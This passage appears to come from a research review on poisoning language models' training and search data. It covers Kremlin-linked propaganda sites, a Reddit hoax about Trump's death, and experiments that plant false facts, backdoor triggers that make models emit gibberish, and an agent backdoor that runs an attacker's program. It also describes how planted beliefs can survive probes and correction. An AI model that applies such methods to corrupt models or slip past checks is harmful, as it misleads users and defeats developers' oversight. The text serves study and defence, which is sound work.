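This explains the links well, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training, because an obscure claim learned in training would also come up only in answer to obscure questions. Turning off web search would have helped show whether training played a part, but Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces because they wanted to see what ordinary users see.

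Later audits also suggest that false claims reach chatbots through search, though their figures vary widely. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI, which tracks online disinformation, chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so its figure is weak evidence about everyday use. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers about claims from another sanctioned Russian outlet. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and that Demos blamed false material placed where chatbots' searches would find it. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when the German broadcaster NDR tried 30 queries, chatbots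 cited Pravda in two.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses such findings to estimate that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The group multiplied survey data on chatbot use by the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches and by further estimates, so an error in any of these figures affects the total. The total also includes answers shaped by web search, so it doesn't measure what models have learned in training.

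DFRLab looked at the training data more directly. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, but it shows that Pravda's text has passed the crawling step. DFRLab predicts that this text will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this prediction because the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

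The researchers tested whether the model had trained on older propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. It did so almost word for word for a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model had clearly trained on the text, but a chatbot built on the same model might still answer correctly if a user asked about the laboratories.

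The researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them. Alternatively, the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording, so this failure does not prove that the text had no influence.

Developers can block sites that investigators have already identified. *TildeOpen LLM* removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its corpus in every language, and also filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. It reports no known earlier model trained with such a filter for state propaganda. But blocking a site doesn't remove copies of its claims from other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles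 that cited Pravda sites as sources. A claim from Pravda repeated in a Wikipedia article enters the corpus under Wikipedia's address.

Governments other than Russia's are also involved in such efforts. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website posing as an American think tank, which published about a hundred reports in nine days to steer chatbots toward pro-Israel arguments. The article warns that such text ends up in training data without its source, but it cites no test of any model.

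### Activists and the rabies story

Some people plant false text as a protest against AI companies. The largest group in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) is the Reddit forum r/poisonai, which the article calls r/poison. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will take them as fact.

Their best-known success came in June 2026, with posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. When people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead, the AI summary above its results stated that he had died of rabies on that date. *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026) describes the campaign as deliberate sabotage meant to draw attention to AI's faults.

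The evidence points to a search summary that drew on bad pages as the source of DuckDuckGo's false report of Trump's death, and gives no reason to think that training changed any model. AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story, which suggests that the model learned it. But *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company's AI tools run on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both came out in 2025, so their original training cannot have included a post from June 2026. The article appeared on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death, and attributes the answer partly to the AI's poor job of combining several sources. The error later disappeared, as expected if the fault lay in the pages the system was reading.

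The same posts could still enter a future corpus. Reddit has not acted against the forum because it considers the content "clearly satire", though it says it removes coordinated fake posts elsewhere on the site. Developers could easily exclude a forum whose purpose is clear from its name, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies clean their data long before training. Developers would find it harder to filter out copies of the story on other sites and news reports such as Dellinger's, which opens with the deadpan claim that Trump has died of rabies.

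## How much false text it takes

A planted page that gets through the filters is one document among billions, and training on it once barely changes a model. Whether the model ends up repeating the page's claim depends mainly on how often it trains on that claim and on what else the corpus contains about the subject.

### How a claim builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of a single exposure to a passage. They took partly trained 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open family of language models, and resumed training with extra passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, some ten times in varied wording, and some only once. The repeats came 100 training steps apart,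 where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after a batch of 2,048 sequences of text. Throughout, the researchers tracked the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a key phrase.

The score jumped soon after each appearance and then sank until the next one. It did not sink all the way back, so the gains from repeated appearances added up. To measure the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain the model kept:

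retained share = (score now − score at the start) ÷ (score at the last peak − score at the start)

The retained share is 1 at the last peak and 0 once the model has lost everything it gained. It fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The decline was linear in the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 after the peak as between steps 100 and 1,000.

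Identical copies produced bigger immediate gains than varied wording, but the model forgot them somewhat faster, and after 2,000 steps the remaining gains were about the same. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 500 billion tokens into pretraining, the rate of forgetting for the exact sentence was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with varied wording. When the test put the fact in new words, the rates were 0.25 and 0.23, and at a later stage of pretraining they were equal. Varied wording may help an attacker more by avoiding the filters developers use to remove duplicates.

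The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Longer pretraining beforehand made no such difference.

Chang and colleagues use these curves to explain why models so rarely learn obscure facts. If the gap between two appearances of a fact is longer than the time the model takes to forget the first, the gains don't accumulate. They call the longest gap that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". This is a hypothesis extrapolated from the forgetting curves. If it holds, an attacker who plants a fixed number of documents should have less success in a larger corpus, because the documents lie further apart.

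### Claims that the corpus contradicts

Nothing else in OLMo's corpus contradicted the passages about Mars, but a claim that California is larger than Texas has to compete with correct text about the two states. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 false comparisons of that kind, along with 50 product preferences. They used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, as much as several hundred novels, which made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. If that text was divided equally among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

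In models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, this was enough to make the planted answers more likely than they were in unpoisoned models, for facts and products alike. The effect survived both fine-tuning and preference training, as did two of the three backdoors. The third, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not. Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrote it, though they add that their models may have been too weak to learn it properly. Safety training includes many refusals to harmful requests, so it directly countered that backdoor, but it probably included nothing about planted facts such as the size of Texas.

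The same study reports that the gibberish-producing backdoor worked with 0.001% of the corpus poisoned. Zhang and colleagues did not test the false comparisons with less than 0.1% of the corpus poisoned in total.

They argue that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone, which supplied 4.3% of the tokens in the corpus they sampled from. But this assumes false edits on a scale that Carlini and colleagues themselves thought unrealistic. The figure would probably be far lower for Dolma 3, because Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of it.

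Graf and colleagues tested smaller doses on three of the product preferences, one at a time. Their lowest dose was about 520,000 planted tokens for the largest model, which ended up only 2.3 percentage points above a clean one after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of the effect survived in a 65-million-parameter model, compared with under 15% in a 709-million-parameter model.

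This result may not contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, who used only about twice as much text per claim and found that the effect survived. They counted any measurable difference from a clean model as survival, so a gap of 2.3 points might have passed. Both studies are evidence that about a million tokens can tilt a small model towards a contradicted claim. Neither shows that so little text would make a large commercial chatbot state the claim outright.

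In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and compared the resulting models with unpoisoned ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, reports that even a small amount of misinformation produced models that could endanger patients. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that language models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified training data.

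Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage, so the team proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. A filter can flag any statement that conflicts with the graph, but the false claim remains in the model's parameters. The filter also depends on the graph covering the subject, so it suits long-established drugs better than new treatments.

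### Mixing true and false in known proportions

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) controlled how much true text the false claims had to compete with, which Zhang and colleagues did not. The researchers took four finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on short passages about 52 well-known facts. They chose a plausible wrong answer for each fact, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and other kinds of text. Each passage gave either the right answer or the wrong one, and the researchers varied the proportion of each.

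When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when 50% were false and to over 55% when 90% or more were false, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The paper's opening summary says that poisoning ratios of 50–100% flip over 55% of answers, but the detailed results support this only for 90% and 100%.

Models trained on an even mix of true and false passages gave false answers far less than half the time. They had already learned the right answers in their original pretraining, so the false text had to overcome that learning as well as the true passages.

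The amount of false text needed depends on how much true text opposes it. The models trained on about 48,000 passages, or some 920 for each fact. When all of them were false, the models' preferences began to shift visibly after about 4,000 passages, or fewer than 80 per fact. When only 10% were false, the models had seen about 90 false passages per fact by the end of training, but also about 830 true ones, and the planted answer remained rare.

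These percentages are shares of the text about a particular fact, not of a whole corpus, since the training text contained only the 52 facts. An attacker who wrote half the passages about France's capital in a real corpus would have poisoned only a tiny share of it.

The models' preferences tended to flip abruptly after long stretches without change, so a test halfway through training could miss a claim that was about to take hold. The poisoning also did wider damage than the paper's summary suggests, and a developer would probably notice it. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell steeply, and models far into the training produced loops and fragments when the researchers asked them to justify a false answer. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer right answers, but their answers were more often vague and less often the planted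 one.

Krestnikov's experiments suggested that an attacker also benefits from having every planted copy make the same false claim. If half the texts about a battle give the right date and the rest are split evenly among five wrong ones, the right date is five times as common as each wrong date, but if all the wrong texts give the same date, it is as common as the right one.

### 250 documents

Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus has to plant more text every year. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 15 billion tokens. An attack on that scale is hard to imagine, so for a time it seemed that growing training sets would solve the problem of data poisoning.

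Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise for one kind of attack. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. To test whether a model had learned the backdoor, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Less predictable text has higher perplexity, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly worse writing.

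One hundred poisoned documents were too few at every model size. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in all of them, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of planted documents each time. Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A chart in Anthropic's published account shows that the smallest model learned the 250-document backdoor last and least strongly, so larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

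Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a chatbot from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Anthropic adds that needing only a small number of documents may not help an attacker much, because the hard part is getting any chosen page into the corpus, and someone who could guarantee a place for one page could make it longer.

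Experiments in 2026 have applied pretraining poisoning to new behaviours, but in smaller models than these. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's program when it processed a file path containing a certain company's name. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, even after a full course of later training on clean data, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

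The largest model still showed some effect when planted text made up 0.0005% of its training data. That was 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. This does not confirm the finding that the number needed stays constant as training data grows, because all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the count and the share of planted text always changed together.

Hu and colleagues also found that, in most set-ups, planting ordinary prose that stated the rule worked better than planting imitation conversations in which an assistant followed it. Graf and colleagues had found the reverse for product preferences, where comments in plain prose had no effect after fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in many ways, including how varied the planted text was and whether other text conflicted with it. Nothing else in Hu and colleagues' corpus contradicted the rule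 about file paths, while a corpus contains plenty of praise for both Boeing and Airbus.

### Why the number does not carry over to false facts

The trigger in the gibberish experiment was a string that rarely appears in normal text. Gibberish followed it almost every time it appeared in the training data, and adding more clean text did not change that. A false claim about elephants is different, because a larger corpus also contains more true text about elephants.

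Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million and another 250 in a corpus of 1 billion. Suppose also that one in every 100,000 ordinary documents contradicts the planted claim, and that none contains the trigger.

| | 10 million documents | 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the corpus | 0.0025% | 0.000025% |
| Backdoor: share of documents with the trigger that are planted | 100% | 100% |
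| False fact: documents that contradict it | 100 | 10,000 |
| False fact: share of documents on the question that are planted | 71% | 2.4% |

The backdoor depends only on the number of poisoned documents, but the false fact depends on the attacker's share, which falls from 71% in the small corpus to 2.4% in the large one. Restoring it to 71% would take 25,000 documents. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, a false share of 10% produced the planted answer less than a tenth of the time, so 2.4% would probably have little effect.

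The result changes if the subject is obscure. If only three documents in the larger corpus give the true founding date of a village football club, 250 planted ones make up 99% of the documents on the question. For such a claim, 250 may be a fair estimate of how many false documents it takes. A single false web page can also dominate search results on these subjects.

Contradictions are also harder to count than they appear in the example. Hardly anybody writes that elephants cannot fly, so the evidence against the claim that they can is indirect, in thousands of passages about how much elephants weigh and how they walk. How much a claim's plausibility affects whether a model accepts it is a separate question.

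Graf and colleagues' results offer some support for measuring false text as a share of the training data, rather than as a count, when other text contradicts the false claim. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share their largest model saw 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest. If only the count mattered, the effect should have been stronger in the larger model, but before fine-tuning it was about the same in both. This evidence is weak, because the effect may already have been near its ceiling at the higher doses. A direct test would plant a fixed number of false statements in increasingly large corpora that contradict them, but neither Graf and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues ran one.

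Even for backdoors, the spacing of the poisoned documents matters as well as their number. Spread evenly, 250 documents are 48 million tokens apart in a dataset of 12 billion tokens and about a billion apart in one of 260 billion. If there is a learnability threshold, wide enough gaps should prevent the model from learning the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not reach gaps that wide, perhaps because larger models learn more from each exposure.

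In a fine-tuning experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that 500 poisoned examples had less effect as clean examples brought the average number of poisoned ones per batch below one. With batches of 128, this happens at around 64,000 clean examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the peak rate of the planted behaviour stayed between 42% and 62% with up to 400,000 clean examples, at which point the average batch held only 0.48 poisoned ones. A constant number therefore seems to be enough only above some minimum, which depends on the model and the behaviour. The distinction also affects defences, since some guarantee protection only up to a set number of poisoned documents.

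For general damage to a model, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one with a share ε of its tokens corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed an approximate power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues used larger doses than studies of targeted attacks do, and they did not test any planted claim or backdoor. If the law also holds at very small doses, general damage shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows. But Souly and colleagues' 250 documents kept their full effect on prompts containing the trigger, so a developer who monitors only average quality would see less and less sign of a backdoor that remained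 just as effective.

All these experiments measure what a model says or which of two answers it prefers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which trained models on false posts collected from Facebook, also examines whether such claims change a model's decisions.

The table separates claims that other text contradicts from those with no rival. Alber and colleagues' medical claims belong in the first group.

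| Study | Models | Dose | Compared with | Result | Rival text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, for 100 comparisons | Unpoisoned models | Planted answers more likely, even after later training | Yes |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001% of tokens, for one product preference | Unpoisoned models | Largest model 2.3 points above a clean one after fine-tuning | Yes, mostly opinion |
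| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion, already pretrained | 10%, 50%, or 90% and over, of passages about 52 facts | Different mixes of true and false | Planted answer in 5–9%, 27–33% and over 55% of cases | Yes, including what the models already knew |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion, partly pretrained | One or ten passages per invented fact | The same model before the first passage | Probability rose with each passage, then faded | No |
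| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | The same prompts without the trigger | Gibberish at every size | No |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | Unpoisoned models | Malicious command for 13.1% to 92.7% of prompts, in 32 attempts each | No |

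## Repeating a claim and believing it

A model can give a planted answer, or prefer it to the true one, without using the claim in any other answer. For example, a model that says elephants can fly might still propose an ordinary fence and no roof when a zoo asks it to design an elephant enclosure. In that case, the planted text has changed how the model answers one question but has had little effect on how it reasons about elephants.

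It is harder to tell whether the model believes the claim, because nobody can look up a belief in a language model. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes these models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies, and argues that the main problem is how to measure them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures three: whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of a true statement. Together these make up belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining.

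### Implanting claims on purpose

Slocum and colleagues studied synthetic document finetuning as a tool for safety research, not as an attack. The method trains a model further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. This is one way to give a model a false belief. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe, for instance, that nobody is testing it, so that they can see how it then behaves.

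For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, for about $80 per claim. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot from Meta, on the mixture, one claim at a time. The 24 claims covered four levels of plausibility.

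| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False account of an event before the model's training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| False account of an event after that date | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days |

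For comparison, they tried two methods that need less compute. One was a prompt that presented the claim as true, written to be as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, a later method related to the one Huynh and Hardouin used to implant the false claim that Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon.

### Using the claim and defending it

One egregious claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a model used the claim, the researchers made requests that didn't mention it. They asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers set aside answers that fitted both.

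Models trained on synthetic documents used the claims in most of these tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting also did well on these tests. AlphaEdit did badly, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others, so a model edited like *PoisonGPT* may contain little about Gagarin's supposed moon landing beyond the sentence someone wrote into it.

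Models prompted with a false claim and models trained on it responded differently when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, though 59% had rejected it. The prompted model gave the true result as soon as the researchers told it to answer from what it actually believed. The trained model repeated the false result through all four turns of argument and attributed the narrow margin to high turnout in rural counties.

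Slocum and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that lengthening its reasoning to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently reduce its belief in the false facts. The model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. It sometimes wrote that 350°F was the common advice and still answered 450°F.

Contradicting documents worked much better than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the models' belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But for most kinds of claim, a search result containing the false account raised an unmodified model's belief by a similar amount, so the researchers attributed the effect to the models' general readiness to accept the contents of documents in their context.

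The egregious claims were brittle. The model trained on a false law of gravity applied that law when it solved physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage stating the law, it identified the law as false. Anyone who had run only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a model produces numbers called activations as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from these activations whether the text is true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 ordinary statements and applied it to the planted claims. For most claims outside the egregious grade, it classed the false version as true and the true version as false.

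That result is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the probe classified claims that came only from a prompt in much the same way, and models often dropped those claims under pressure. So the researchers ran a stricter test on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 topics they had not trained the model on, and searched for a single pattern in the activations that separated true from false. Each time, they tested the pattern on a topic left out of the search.

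This search picked out most of the false claims, including the egregious and subtle ones. It missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. By this measure, the most plausible falsehoods were indistinguishable from real knowledge.

The search can pick out a claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the search partly relied on traces of this tone. The tone also offers a way to detect implanted claims. When the researchers asked a model whether it held any surprising beliefs, it often named the one they had implanted.

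### What makes a claim take hold

A claim's plausibility, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer before any training on it, accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Flying elephants are therefore a poor choice for an attacker who wants more than a direct answer, because the claim would probably fail under questioning, as the one about the law of gravity did.

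The apparent credibility of the documents mattered much less than whether they agreed with one another. Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted each other on details, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders instead of names. Revising them to be consistent or to state the claim more directly made the models' belief much stronger, while making them more realistic did little. They also tried attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and found no difference. (Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests.) This fits Krestnikov's finding that training filters out scattered errors better than consistent ones, and suggests that developers cannot count on a model learning on its own to distrust disreputable sources.

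The researchers put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as before.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the models answered direct questions about as well as before, but used the claim much less in indirect tasks. An attacker who pastes one paragraph everywhere may therefore get a model that gives the planted answer without believing it much, which direct questions cannot detect.

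These conditions were unusually favourable for implanting a claim. Half of the training documents concerned one subject, and no later training followed that could weaken their effect. The claims began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, which a supplier of training data could provide far more easily than someone posting comments. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found shallower effects. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour in related tasks. Those subjects involve attitudes more than checkable facts, which may explain some of the difference in results.

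### Guess the Capital

Slocum and colleagues used a model to judge whether an answer drew on a false claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu avoided this by building a decision whose outcome depends only on the model's factual answers. They further trained eight models on short statements about countries and their capitals. For certain countries, one copy of each model received 1,000 extra statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and a matched copy received 1,000 extra statements naming the true one.

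They first tested each copy directly, by giving it five sentence openings about a country's capital and checking whether the true or the false city was more probable. Then they played a game they call Guess the Capital:

1. A program sets out eight cards, each naming a city. One is the true capital, one is the false capital and six are other cities.
2. It gives each card a different pattern of seven yes-or-no answers. Any two patterns differ in exactly four places.
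3. It asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The model never sees the whole board and does not know that a decision depends on its answers.
4. It picks the card whose pattern has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers.

The program's rule never changes, so the card can change only if the model's answers change. One wrong answer doesn't change the card, because the right card is still the closest match. More wrong answers can produce an odd result, as in this invented round.

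| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Paris | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Berlin | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Rome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |

Of the four questions that distinguish Paris from Berlin, the model answered two as if the capital were Paris and two as if it were Berlin, which leaves a three-way tie with Rome. The program breaks ties by how confident the model was in each answer, so it may pick Rome, which nobody planted.

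The table below gives the results for the eight models, averaged over five training runs each. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the copy with true statements and the second for the copy with false ones.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game | True capital picked in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
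| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The false capital won almost every direct test, yet in the game the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Overall accuracy fell by more than that. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points, and picking the false capital accounts for only 10.3 of them. Much of the rest probably came from mixed answers like those in the example.

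The game tolerates errors, which hides some of the effect, but the gap existed before the program combined the answers. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models, even though it had favoured the false capital in every direct test. The doses were also extreme, with false statements making up about 35% of the training tokens in the recipe for the two smallest models.

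### Right answers and wrong decisions

With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases on the direct test, so an auditor using that test would have passed those facts. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's result changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 such boards for the next larger model.

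The direct test records only which capital is ahead. For the facts that passed in the smallest model, the true capital's lead in average log probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. The model scored the two capitals almost equally, so a slightly different question could put the false one ahead.

Tian and Rizoiu also found a few cases in which a false capital changed a model's answer about another fact. A poisoned model answered "euro" when asked only for France's currency, but when asked to name the capital first and then the currency, it gave London and the pound sterling. Only four prompts met the strict conditions for this test, all in one trained model, so the result shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

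Developers who find a false fact would probably try to train it away. More training on text that left out the affected countries did not help, and in one experiment false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. But in a version of the experiment where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, the corrected models picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picking and 88.4% for clean models given the same correction. The corrected models' answers to the game's questions had become nearly useless, but the models had not gone back to the false capital, which came up on only 25 of 825 boards.

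This striking result comes from a narrow experiment, with one model of 1.5 billion parameters and three training runs. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they would in a real corpus, accuracy in the game was 82.7% after correction. With Llama and Gemma, clean models also lost the ability to make the decision after the same extra training, so those runs cannot show that poisoning caused the loss.

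### A story that outlasted its number

A real-world falsehood usually has several parts, and a model may learn some without the others. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The 100 planted passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a far smaller share than in the game.

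When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that did not mention arson. Only seven gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

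The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led models to repeat the story. Even with the correct count of 24, passages about "arrests for arson" led models to report such arrests in 7 of 12 answers. Passages that gave the incorrect count of 183 but correctly described charges led to no reports of arrests, though models repeated the 183 in 5 of 12 answers. Checking only the numbers would have missed the wording that led models to report arrests for arson.

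When asked how many people police had charged, the models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers applied two rules to each reply, one testing whether the count was above 50 and the other whether it was above 100. But wrong outcomes rose over the same period, from 78 to 86 out of 96, because most of the models' new answers were also far too high. The false posts explain only part of this, since models that had seen only neutral text finished with 68 wrong outcomes and those trained on corrected posts with 48.

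### When a falsehood stops looking false

Slocum and colleagues' strict search could pick up any difference between planted claims and real knowledge, including differences of tone. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked specifically for words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words those activations favour. After the model had read a claim, they counted how many of the top ten words at each layer came from a list of such words, and averaged the counts.

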